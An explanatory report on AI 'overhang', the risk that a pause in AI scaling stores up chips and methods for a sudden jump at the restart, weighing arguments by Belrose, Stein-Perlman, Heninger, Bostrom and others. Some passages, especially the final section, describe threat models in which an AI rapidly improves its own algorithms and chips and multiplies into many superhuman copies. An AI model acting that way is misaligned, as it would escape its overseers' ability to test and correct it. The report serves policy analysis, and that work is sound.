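# Overhang during an AI scaling pause and the risk of a sharp restart

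## What an overhang is and what can pile up

In artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is the amount by which the capability of AI systems could rise quickly, using inputs that already exist, once an obstacle is removed. The obstacle may be a method nobody has found yet, a shortage, a law, or an agreement between companies. The idea matters mostly because of proposals to slow or halt AI development. If the best systems stay the same for two years while chip factories keep running and researchers keep writing papers, the end of the halt might bring two years of progress in a few months, which could be worse than no halt at all. Other people think progress would resume at its old pace, or that the two-year halt would greatly benefit the rest of society. Much of the disagreement depends on what inputs a new AI model needs and which of them can be saved for use after a halt.

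### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the developers have a base model. It can continue almost any kind of text, including computer code, but it is an unreliable assistant because it may continue a question instead of answering it.

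Developers then train the model further. Some of this training uses examples and ratings from people to make the model follow instructions. Some of it is reinforcement learning on reasoning, which became a large part of the work from 2024 on. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a proof or working code, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. It doesn't change the parameters, but it competes with training for the same sort of chips.

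Engineers count training compute, the arithmetic that goes into training a model, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Producing one token at inference takes about 2 × N. Divide the one by the other, and the compute that trained a model turns out to be enough to produce about 3 × D tokens with it, three times as much text as it trained on. Training is a huge expense that comes once, and each running copy afterwards is cheap.

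AI progress depends on chips, algorithms, data and money, which can partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm gets the same result with less computation, so researchers often combine larger training runs and better methods into one measure, "effective compute", the amount of compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an analysis of how far AI systems might speed up their own development, puts effective compute growth at roughly tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years.

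Some of these inputs last better than others. Chips stay in their data centres, though they age and newer ones outclass them. Published methods and text remain available, and people add to the text daily. Investors, however, can move their money elsewhere at short notice. Installed compute, the total capacity of the AI chips in place whatever they are doing, is also larger than the compute that one company could turn to one training run next month. Chips that sit in small lots at many sites, or that are busy serving customers, count fully towards installed compute but only partly towards the possible training run.

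### Where the idea comes from

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave an early statement of the argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, presented at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010. The paper challenged a line of reasoning then popular among AI forecasters: computers as powerful as the brain will soon be cheap, cheap hardware will lead to the software within about two decades, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The second step is the weak one. In his summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress in AI depended on a few rare ideas, which come one after another and which extra staff cannot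 speed up much.

The two men argued that what happens after the first human-level AI depends on whether hardware or ideas had been the obstacle. If hardware is the obstacle, the first such AI will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little capacity for extra copies, and further progress will have to wait for new chips. If ideas are the obstacle, hardware will keep improving well beyond what is needed, and when the last idea is found there will be room for a great many copies, or for much faster ones. Sandberg concluded that anyone who thinks the software is easy should expect early and fairly gradual change, while anyone who thinks it is hard should expect late and very sudden change. The blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, making the same point. He said that every year without the right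 algorithm is another year of Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, so the first AI may run on a computer several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than it needs.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the idea in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang*, which cites their chapter, focuses on software rather than chips. It defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than earlier ones did. By that definition, an overhang can exist even if the hardware has not grown, as long as earlier programs used it inefficiently.

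The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, put the idea into a general account of how fast a machine might improve once it had reached human level. He wrote the speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance because easy improvements are available but unused. Besides hardware overhang, Bostrom described content overhang, which is ready-made material, such as the internet, that a system can absorb once it is capable enough. He also described algorithm overhang, a stock of already designed improvements, which he thought possible but perhaps less likely. He roughly estimated that buying more computers might easily add several orders of magnitude of computing power and customised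 chips one or two, while new factories normally take years. How much a purchase adds depends on where the project starts. A program that runs on a single PC can grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, but one that already fills a supercomputer is far more expensive to scale.

Members of a LessWrong reading group on the book objected to this in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* (2014). They argued that cheap hardware and the internet's content would be so helpful that developers would surely have used both before reaching human level. The objection has held up fairly well for content, since developers pretrain models from scratch on much of the internet. It is weaker for hardware, because it assumes that developers are free to use the hardware available to them, which they are not during a pause.

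*Hardware overhang* (2018), a short entry by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, describes a hardware overhang as a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI when someone writes the software for it. Soon after the first such system, there would probably be many. If the software instead arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

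Up to this point, the obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the program. In 2023, the obstacle under discussion became policy. Sam Altman (2023), the head of OpenAI, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that if AGI, meaning AI generally smarter than humans, came sooner, progress from there to stronger systems would more likely be slow, "due to less of a compute overhang". A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The overhang gave opponents an objection, and Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, included the danger of a fast takeoff in a longer case against pausing. In this debate, an overhang can build up at any level of capability, not just before human-level AI, whenever developers who could train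 something bigger are not allowed to.

### Choosing a meaning

By then the word had too many meanings. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote on the subject for AI Impacts, asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition was useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim has no clear meaning until the speaker says which methods. He advised people to define the term whenever they use it, because many listeners will otherwise understand it differently.

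*Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) defines overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly raise capability, mainly through larger training runs, if they chose to and nobody stopped them. The paper measures overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute.

This report uses "overhang" in a similar sense, but counts capability, whichever input it comes from. Hardware overhang is the part due to computing capacity that developers could quickly turn to training or running stronger AI. Algorithmic overhang is the part due to known or easily found methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale. Deployment overhang is a separate concept, the gap between what existing models can do and what people and organisations use them for. People who favour a slowdown value it because closing it takes no new model.

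A hypothetical company's largest training run used 10²⁶ FLOP, and its best model scores 100 on some scale of capability. Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points. The company has achieved one such increase a year by making its training runs four times as large and its methods 2.5 times as efficient (4 × 2.5 = 10). Then a pause holds the score at 100 for two years, while the company keeps buying chips and its researchers keep finding better methods at the usual rate.

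After the two years, the chips allow a run 16 times as large. In Stein-Perlman's unit, that is an overhang of 1.2 orders of magnitude, which adds 12 points. The untried methods add a further factor of 6.25, or 8 points. Together, the hardware and algorithmic overhangs add 20 points, the same gain the company would have made without the halt. This assumes the company can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once, and much of the dispute is about whether it can.

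Under the 2018 definition, overhang is measured by how many copies of a model the available chips could run. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and took 100 days to train. By the rule of thumb above, the chips that trained it could then run about 116,000 copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, and 16 times as many chips could run about 1.9 million. Real chips are less efficient at inference, so the true figures would be lower. If the missing idea for a human-level model of this size turned up after the two flat years instead of before them, the company would start with 1.9 million copies instead of 116,000. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's essay, a reader guesses that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and needs about 8 to run. A cap on training runs alone does not reduce this gap between the chips needed to train a model and the chips needed to run it.

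If customers give the model only jobs that a model with a score of 70 could do, the deployment overhang is 30 points of unused ability, which was already unused before the halt.

### Stalls and pauses, jumps and speed

The account so far applies to any stall, meaning a period in which an input or a capability stops growing at its former rate, whatever the cause. A pause is a deliberate halt to raising frontier capability, whether by a company, a government or an agreement. "Pacing", a term from 2026, covers deliberate slowing, even if it stops short of a halt. A company that withholds a finished model from its customers while training the next one has not paused in this sense, and as Stein-Perlman points out, it keeps learning how to make stronger models.

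Two years of flat scores can leave very different overhangs, depending on the cause. If a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP but allows chip purchases and research to continue, the 20 points are available when the treaty ends. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, calls such a store of compute and unused methods "dry tinder" for a race. If the treaty also stops chip purchases, 8 points remain. If there is no treaty and investors stop funding the company, it buys no chips, loses its researchers, and may have almost no overhang, though its score was just as flat. If the company kept training larger models that were no better because some method was missing, capability stalled while training compute kept growing. Shulman and Sandberg had this last case in mind in 2010, and a treaty need not work the same way. Stein-Perlman also observes that as long as a restriction stays in force and nobody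 evades it, it does not matter how far the laboratories could leap without it.

"Faster progress" after a restart can also mean either a one-time jump in capability or a period of faster improvement. If the company can start its largest possible run on the first day, using all the new methods, its score jumps to 120 a few months later and then rises by 10 points a year, as it did before the halt. But very large runs may take practice, in which case the company might gain 15 points a year until it has used up its stock. Its score would then take 16 months to reach 120, and the company would need four years to reach 160, the point at which it would be back where it would have been without the halt. Both cases count as catch-up, meaning progress after a stall that is faster than before it and so recovers part of the lost time. However, an inspector who has to test each new model would have months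 to do so in the first case and years in the second.

Stein-Perlman reduces the matter to a pair of simplified models. Either there is an underlying curve of progress to which laboratories return as soon as they may, or progress resumes at the old rate and a pause of two years leaves them two years behind for good. He places the truth somewhere in the middle and does not claim to know where. The middle is easy to write down. Let C be capability when the pause begins, g the normal gain per year, τ the length of the pause in years, and s the share of the lost progress that comes back at the restart. Then capability t years after the pause began, once the restart is over, is

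C + g × (t − τ) + s × g × τ

and the delay that survives is (1 − s) × τ. For the invented company C is 100, g is 10 and τ is 2. With s = 1 the score goes straight to 120 and the pause has bought no lasting delay. With s = 0 the company stays 20 points short of its old path. With s = ½ it jumps to 110 and remains one year late.

An overhang is a finite stock, so even with s = 1 it can only return the company to its old path. If the company were still gaining 15 points a year in the fifth year after the restart, the extra gain would have to come from another source, perhaps new investors or AI systems that had begun to help with the research.

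## The view that a pause stores up a jump

Proponents of the overhang argument think that s, the share of lost progress recovered at the restart, is close to 1, and that the recovery would take months rather than years. AI Impacts reduces the claim to two conditions: someone suddenly lifts or evades the restriction, and developers can catch up to where they would otherwise have been.

### How the jump builds up

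Suppose a law forbids training runs larger than the largest one so far. The best models stop growing while chips keep improving. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose expects this of any realistic pause, because the same chips are used in consumer electronics and many kinds of commercial and scientific work, which makes a ban on improving them politically much harder. Every year a given sum buys more computation, and data centres add chips to serve customers of the existing models.

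Researchers can also test new training methods on small models during the pause and keep the ones that work. Users still see some improvement, since a developer can have an existing model attempt a problem many times, compare the attempts and check its own work. Belrose points out that better hardware makes this cheaper, so capability still rises a little under a cap on training. Customers still want better models, and a company that expects the law to lapse has a reason to keep its staff and its building plans.

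AI Impacts lists several ordinary ways the law behind a pause could end overnight: it may expire without being extended, a court may strike it down, or a government may repeal it after a "Sputnik moment", a sudden fear that a foreign rival is pulling ahead. Belrose emphasizes rivals most. She assumes that some countries will stay outside the pause, and that as they catch up, the pressure to lift it quickly will leave little room for a careful schedule. Once the pause ends, every developer can start a training run with all the chips and methods it has gathered, so a single new model reflects several years of growth at once.

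### Three years of growth in one run

The size of the jump depends on what has been growing. Belrose uses the price-performance of graphics chips, meaning the computation that a dollar buys, which doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. Over a three-year halt that gives

2^(3 / 2.5) ≈ 2.3

Training compute has grown much faster. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites a doubling time of about six months since the early 2010s, which over three years gives

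2^(3 / 0.5) = 2⁶ = 64

The first figure reflects only cheaper chips, so it describes a developer who returns after three years with the same budget. The second also includes growth in spending on each run. It holds only if developers keep buying chips during the pause as they would have without one, and can use all the new capacity in a single run on the day the pause ends. Doubling every six months is the same as the fourfold yearly growth of the invented company in the previous section, so the capability scale from that example can also be used here.

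| | Cheaper chips, same budget | Training compute stays on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| Growth over a three-year halt | 2.3-fold | 64-fold |
| Overhang in orders of magnitude | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Jump for the invented company | 4 points | 18 points |
| Equivalent in ordinary growth of training runs | 7 months | 3 years |

Three years of better methods would add up to 12 more points in either column, if research kept its usual pace.

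If cheaper chips were the only change during the halt, the first run afterward would be a smaller step up than the company normally takes in a year. Belrose's examples involve longer pauses, with a 16-fold jump after ten years and a 256-fold jump after twenty. But training runs on the six-month trend grow 16-fold in two years, and cheaper chips alone would take fifteen years to produce the 64-fold jump in the second column. So the hardware argument against a pause of a few years depends mostly on continued spending, and much less on the falling price of computation.

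Belrose's essay also contains a tension. She expects gradual progress without a pause partly because capability follows a power law in training compute, so each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Those diminishing returns would also make the jump after a pause smaller. The invented company would gain 12 points from a 16-fold larger run, after ten years in which it would otherwise have gained 100.

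Belrose thinks lifting the cap slowly would only partly help, because the compute that developers may legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. Suppose compute normally doubles every six months, and after a three-year halt the government gradually raises the cap over another three years until developers are back on their old path. Developers would have to fit twelve doublings into those last three years, the six they missed during the halt and the six they would normally make. Compute would then double every three months, twice the normal speed. A cap that rises only at the normal speed avoids this, but it has to stay in force indefinitely.

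### Why a jump would be dangerous

A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger. Belrose believes that almost all the risk of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals comes from fast takeoffs, and that even a moderately abrupt takeoff is considerably riskier than a smooth one. She argues that developers make complex systems safe by trial and error, watching how a model behaves, correcting it and trying again. When each model is only modestly stronger than the last, they can also use older, well-tested models to help check the new one. After a big enough jump, the new model may be too advanced for either the developers or the models they trust to check.

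In the 64-fold case, a company building one new model a year would have trained models with 4 and 16 times the old compute before reaching 64 times. After the pause, it goes straight to 64 times. If the ability to break into computer networks without help appeared in a clumsy form at 16 times and became reliable at 64 times, testers would have a year's warning without a pause. After a pause, they would first find the ability in a model that was already good at it.

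AI Impacts adds that time is more useful when models are close to dangerous, because researchers can then study systems much like the ones that worry them, and governments can see more clearly what they have to prepare for. An early pause that ends in a jump replaces some of that time with less useful time earlier on. Belrose is even more pessimistic about the early time. She argues that during a pause, researchers who work on making AI do what people intend can test their ideas only on the old models. She compares this to the years before 2020, when they had no general-purpose system to study and produced theories that she regards as largely a dead end. The comparison seems too harsh, because researchers in a pause would have models to experiment on that nobody had in 2015.

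The other danger is that more developers could make the jump. A cap stops the leaders, but developers behind them can keep advancing until they reach it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, describes one way a moratorium could backfire, which is that it might leave many actors crowded just below the threshold, ready to race when it lifts. Even the slow improvement in chips matters here, because a training run that costs $100 million when the pause begins would cost about $44 million after three years and about $6 million after ten. If methods also improve 2.5-fold a year, as they do for the invented company, matching the original $100 million model would cost less than $3 million after three years. Cheaper chips may therefore add little to the leader's jump but still let in many new competitors, some of them probably less careful.

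### Arguments for going early

Altman compared four scenarios, in which AGI comes soon or late and the takeoff afterwards is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI considered an early AGI with a slow takeoff the safest of the four. A late AGI with a slow takeoff would seem even safer, since it gives people as much time during the takeoff and more time before it. The argument therefore depends on the compute-overhang claim from the previous section, that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early. Altman also thought that coordination would be easier if AGI came early. The slow takeoff would give people time to work out safety by experiment and to adapt.

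This fitted OpenAI's practice of releasing each stronger system to the public as it came. Altman defended that practice as a way to learn from weaker versions and minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Yet in the same essay he suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. Such a limit is a standard way to create an overhang, so he evidently did not think the danger ruled out every restriction.

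The argument also supports hurrying only if an earlier AGI would have less spare hardware available to it. A company that reaches AGI sooner by buying many more chips shortens the timeline without shrinking the overhang. Better algorithms might shorten it while chips are still scarce, which is closer to what the argument requires. In a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay, one reader suspected that the argument was an after-the-fact justification for what Altman wanted to do anyway, and pointed to the profit motive. The reader also thought that releasing ChatGPT had made coordination worse, which, if true, would undercut one of the two advantages claimed for reaching AGI early.

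Bostrom, whose 2014 book gave the idea its general form, returned to it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people now alive should want AI far beyond human ability, given that delay allows more safety work but people keep dying of disease and old age in the meantime. In his models, the best course under many assumptions is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

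He then lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, including overhang. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, he writes, ending it could bring "explosive advances in AI" that are riskier than steady progress, and the world would have had no chance to learn from weaker systems. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer-grade hardware and nobody can govern it any more.

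Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely or how large the jump would be. He also leaves it out of his basic model, where the chance of catastrophe at launch falls as safety work continues. A serious overhang would slow that fall and might make waiting increase the danger. The risk is smaller for the short pause he favours. If training compute doubles every six months, a six-month halt stores up a factor of two. A long halt at the same late stage would store up more, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects to one such proposal for this reason.

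### A prediction from 2020

An overhang can also exist without a ban. In 2020, just after OpenAI presented GPT-3, Andy Jones wrote that he was worried that "we're in an overhang right now". He thought the overhang was money that companies could spend on larger models but hadn't. He estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and development and about as much again on buildings and equipment, so a billion dollars for a model a hundred times larger would be a small part of their budgets. He expected GPT-3 to prompt projects of that size at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

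Nine months after Jones predicted that companies would scale to a hundred times the compute of GPT-3 within months, none had publicly announced anything close, and he conceded that reality had fallen substantially short of his fears. He said that by "months" he had meant 18 at most. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows only eightfold in that time and takes more than three years to grow a hundredfold, so he had in effect predicted a sharp break from the trend.

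Jones correctly predicted that companies would pay for far larger models, but they did so years later than Jones expected. Jones estimated that training GPT-3 took the equivalent of 500 chips running for a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer known to Epoch at the time, as drawing about 300 megawatts, and estimates that a machine ten times that size might hold over a million chips. That suggests Colossus has something like 100,000 chips. Running it for three months would provide 25,000 chip-years, 50 times Jones's figure for GPT-3. Each of the newer chips is also several times faster, so the total computation would be well over 100 times GPT-3's.

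Jones had already given some of the reasons in his post. The chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1% of what Nvidia, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a quarter. A project a hundred times larger would have taken a whole quarter's sales, several at once would have exhausted the supply, and factories could not have raised output enough within months. Engineers would also have had to make hundreds of thousands of chips work together, whereas GPT-3 had used hundreds. The people who controlled the budgets were not convinced either, and Jones later said that persuading them had turned out to be much harder than he had thought.

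Unlike developers in 2020, developers coming out of a pause would already believe in large training runs, and if chip purchases had continued, the chips would already be in data centres rather than on order. They might still lack practice with runs of the new size. The 2020 episode is therefore good evidence that money alone does not produce a quick jump, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the hardware is already in place.

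## The view that progress resumes at its old pace

Other people expect little or no jump at a restart. They put s, the share of lost progress recovered at that point, close to 0, so they expect a two-year halt to delay everything after it by about two years. They could be right even if chips pile up during the halt, if a stronger model also needs things that developers get only by building the models before it, such as practice with large training runs, experienced staff and revenue.

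### Two models of a restart

In Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts, two simplified models differ by two years on when a hypothetical company reaches a score of 120 after a two-year halt. If laboratories return to an underlying curve, the company reaches that score soon after the restart. If they only continue from where they stopped, it needs another two years.

The models also give different results for a company that stops alone. If it was a year ahead of its nearest rival and halts for a year, it regains its lead under the return model and loses it for good under the continuation model. In practice, the company would get some help from what its rivals learned during the halt. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist saves effort by riding behind the leader. Followers can copy methods that already work, train on the leader's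 outputs, and buy training material after its price has fallen. The article estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting. When a halt binds every company, none of them moves ahead for the others to copy, so the continuation model fits a general pause better than a pause by one company.

Stein-Perlman suggests questions that would help to show how close each model of progress is to the truth. One is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If the answer is "only a little", progress comes almost entirely from compute, and a laboratory with enough saved-up chips should return to the curve. But if methods improve 2.5-fold a year, as the invented company's do, the same compute was only about a hundredth as effective five years earlier. Some of that difference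 is due to methods that researchers could keep finding during a pause by testing them on small models. The rest is due to experience with larger and larger runs, which a pause prevents.

He rejects a full return to the curve partly because of that experience. He argues that a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. Hardware failures are one example. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 1,000 chips loses one about every two days, and engineers can restart the job by hand. A cluster of 100,000 loses one about every 26 minutes, so the software has to recover by itself without losing much work. Engineers find many of the software's bugs only when they run it at that size.

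His other reason is that AI progress feeds back into itself. A stronger model can help researchers build the next one, bring in revenue to pay for it, attract investors and staff, and provide useful data from its users. On the hypothetical company's old path, the model that scored 110 would have helped to build the one that scored 120, but after a halt there is no such model to help. Feedback can also slow progress, because a frightening new capability could turn the public or the government against stronger AI. Stein-Perlman thinks that feedback speeds progress up on balance, which makes a full catch-up less realistic.

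In a model between these two, powerful AI arrives later than it would have without a pause, but the final period before it arrives is shorter. A comment under *AI pause will likely backfire* quotes a version of this, in which progress gradually makes up part of the lost time.

### Steps that have to wait

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 LessWrong post, makes a broader case for a slow restart. It argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that goes into stronger AI. Chip companies would spend less on research and new production, investors would put less into AI research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Better methods might also come more slowly if finding them takes large experiments, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes. The post concedes that a jump would be less surprising if a pause held back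 only one input while the others kept growing. But it expects a pause to hold back nearly all of them, and many depend on one another in sequence, so working through the overhang might take almost as long as making the same progress without a pause.

The effect of such a sequence is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let f be the share of development time that goes to steps nobody can skip or do in parallel, however many chips are available. Training a model, finding its faults and using them to design the next model are probably steps of this kind. If saved-up chips and methods remove all the other waiting, the company can go at most 1/f times as fast as before. After a halt of τ years, it then needs

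τ × f / (1 − f)

years to get back to its old path. For a two-year halt, that is 8 months if f is a quarter, two years if f is a half, and 18 years if f is nine-tenths. Ordered steps therefore mainly make the catch-up slower. They prevent it altogether only if f is 1, but at nine-tenths the difference hardly matters to anyone planning for the restart. The post doesn't estimate anything like f, and its conclusion requires a high value.

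Because data centres take years to build, a short halt can cause both a hardware overhang and a lasting delay, unless the company cancels the orders it has already placed. Suppose a data centre takes two years from order to opening, and the company places no orders during a two-year halt. The data centres it ordered earlier still open during the halt, so at the restart it has as much compute as if it had never stopped. Its AI progress can jump at first, but no new data centres open for the next two years, which leaves its compute two years behind schedule.

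The post also treats the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence against a sharp jump. It reasons that manufacturers who couldn't keep up with demand in a boom were unlikely to expand as fast after their largest customers stopped buying. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) discusses another shortage, in the spring of 2026. When every chip is busy, there are no idle chips to bring into use after a pause. This argument is weaker if a pause only caps training runs, because the busy chips will mostly be serving customers, and their owners can move some of them to training as soon as the cap ends. Customers would get slower or more expensive service for a while, which a company in a race might accept.

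The post argues that people treat a fast restart, a side effect of a pause, as more important than the delay itself without showing that it is. It does not deny that a fast restart could be harmful. But it argues that a pause would leave safety researchers with less useful time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. If developers took as long to make the same progress as they would have without a pause, the researchers would lose nothing.

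### A search for precedents

Jeffrey Heninger looked for evidence outside AI in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), and his short answer was "No." He imagined a five-year worldwide ban on all progress in AI capability, which then ends completely. He defined the overhang as the difference between what AI can do because of the pause and what it could have done without one.

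To find a parallel, he needed a technology that depends heavily on some input, as vehicles depend on engines and large structures on steel. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had to stop its progress while the input kept improving. When progress resumed, it had to be faster than before because of the better input.

Heninger reviewed 21 case studies from AI Impacts' investigation of sudden technological progress and the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, most of which track a technology's cost and the quantity produced. He looked through several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a flat stretch, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he saw that shape, he checked the cause. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

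The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Someone broke the record in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, and the next two years brought extremely rapid gains. These gains came from the jet engine, which engineers had developed for military aircraft during the war but private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. The record still did not quite return to its trend of 1920 to 1940, and another flat period followed. Heninger adds that the pursuit was economically unimportant. Record cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars, and someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner if more money had been at stake. The rapid gains came 18 years after the war ended, and their timing depended on when jet engines went on sale.

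Optical fibre fits the expected shape better. Its capacity, measured as bandwidth times distance, grew steadily, levelled off and then quickly returned to the trend. Each earlier generation of cable had needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts, as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. Heninger excludes both because he is asking about pauses imposed from outside, and these slowdowns were not. They still show that progress can be unusually fast after a stall that ends with a new method, so his "No" doesn't cover the kind of overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described in 2010.

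Heninger looked at Prohibition in the United States, which ended completely in 1933 after 13 years. Manufacturing improved greatly during that time, so alcohol might have become much cheaper as soon as it was legal, but he found no usable figures on cost. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost, though drinking also depends on habits and incomes.

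A reader of the survey proposed the navies between the world wars as another case. Agreements beginning with the Washington Naval Conference almost ended the construction of new battleship fleets until the agreements lapsed in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By the reader's count, the United States afterwards built only 10 new battleships but 141 aircraft carriers. Heninger found total tonnage figures for many navies that seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval-history blogger then convinced him that the figures were unreliable, with some off by a factor of ten, and he found no better ones. Heninger also thought that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. Similarly, the blogger said the United States built so many carriers because it was at war.

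That makes the navies poor evidence for stored-up progress, but they are still relevant to AI. Belrose expects a pause to end under pressure from foreign rivals. If it does, governments may spend far more on AI than before, and progress may be fast whether or not any was stored up during the pause.

### Why examples might be rare

Heninger offers several explanations, which he calls speculative. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. The people who won the ban are still there when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposes it has less money than before. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules have remained tighter than they were before 1974. Such lasting restrictions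 may well be why overhangs are rare, but they don't show how fast developers would catch up if a government did lift a ban completely.

His explanation, based on investment and staffing, bears on how quickly progress would restart. New technologies often lose money and depend on the expectation of later success. Even a temporary ban weakens that expectation, because people reasonably suspect that it will last. Investors leave quickly and may return quickly, but researchers move to other fields, students choose other careers, and rebuilding the workforce takes longer. The effect should be much stronger for a ban of several years than for a six-month halt.

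Heninger uses nuclear power as an example of how little catch-up people expect outside AI. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope to cut costs by a factor of 10, back to the level of the 1960s. If costs returned to the old trend instead, reactors would become about a million times cheaper. Heninger concedes that nobody should extend the trend that far, and he had fitted it to only four years of data. A reader objected that nuclear engineers do have an overhang of better designs that they have hardly used, but thought looser rules would bring slow growth at first because the workforce, mines and factories that would have grown up around those designs don't exist.

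Heninger concludes that overhang is plausible and worth considering, but should not be the default assumption. He thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if the ban ended at all. The several hundred graphs are weaker evidence for this than they might seem, because most technologies have never had a pause imposed from outside while their main input kept improving.

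### Whether AI is an exception

A comment on the survey at AI Impacts suggests why AI might behave differently. Progress in many technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause. AI progress may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses the best models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing, presents the overhang argument the same way, claiming that a six-month pause "wouldn't slow hardware progress at all".

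Heninger did not reply to the comment, but the survey contains a partial answer. Fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so stopping record attempts could not slow engine development. But AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. If AI developers buy fewer chips, chip companies have less reason to improve them.

How much less they would buy is uncertain. The policy researcher Anton Leicht argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024) that computing power, energy supply and skilled staff may keep growing while AI capability stands still, because many other industries need them. The investment firm Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* attributes demand for compute to better models and wider use. A deliberate slowdown would threaten only the demand that comes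 from better models, and the firm expects wider use to keep raising demand.

Even a large fall in purchases leaves much of the overhang in place. After a two-year halt with normal purchases, the invented company could train a model with 16 times the old compute, for a gain of 12 points. If it bought half as many new chips, its compute would still grow 8.5-fold, for a gain of about 9 points. With a tenth as many, the gain would be 4 points. The gain shrinks proportionally less than purchases do because every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so the first extra chips count most. In Gan's model, too, a laboratory catches up after a pause because its compute grows while it waits. The comment is therefore a good answer to Heninger's point about chip demand, but it doesn't address the arguments about practice, staff and the help that each model gives in building the next.

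### Sudden change without a pause

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. On the book's website, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* discusses whether developers should hurry so that the smartest AI always needs a large part of the world's computing hardware, which would supposedly keep change gradual.

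The website's main objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds, so steady growth in hardware can still produce sudden change. Human intelligence developed gradually by the standards of human lives, but too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a large share of the world's computers to run might design better algorithms and chips, and soon there could be a thousand AIs, all smarter than people and thinking thousands of times faster. AI has plenty of room to become more efficient, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

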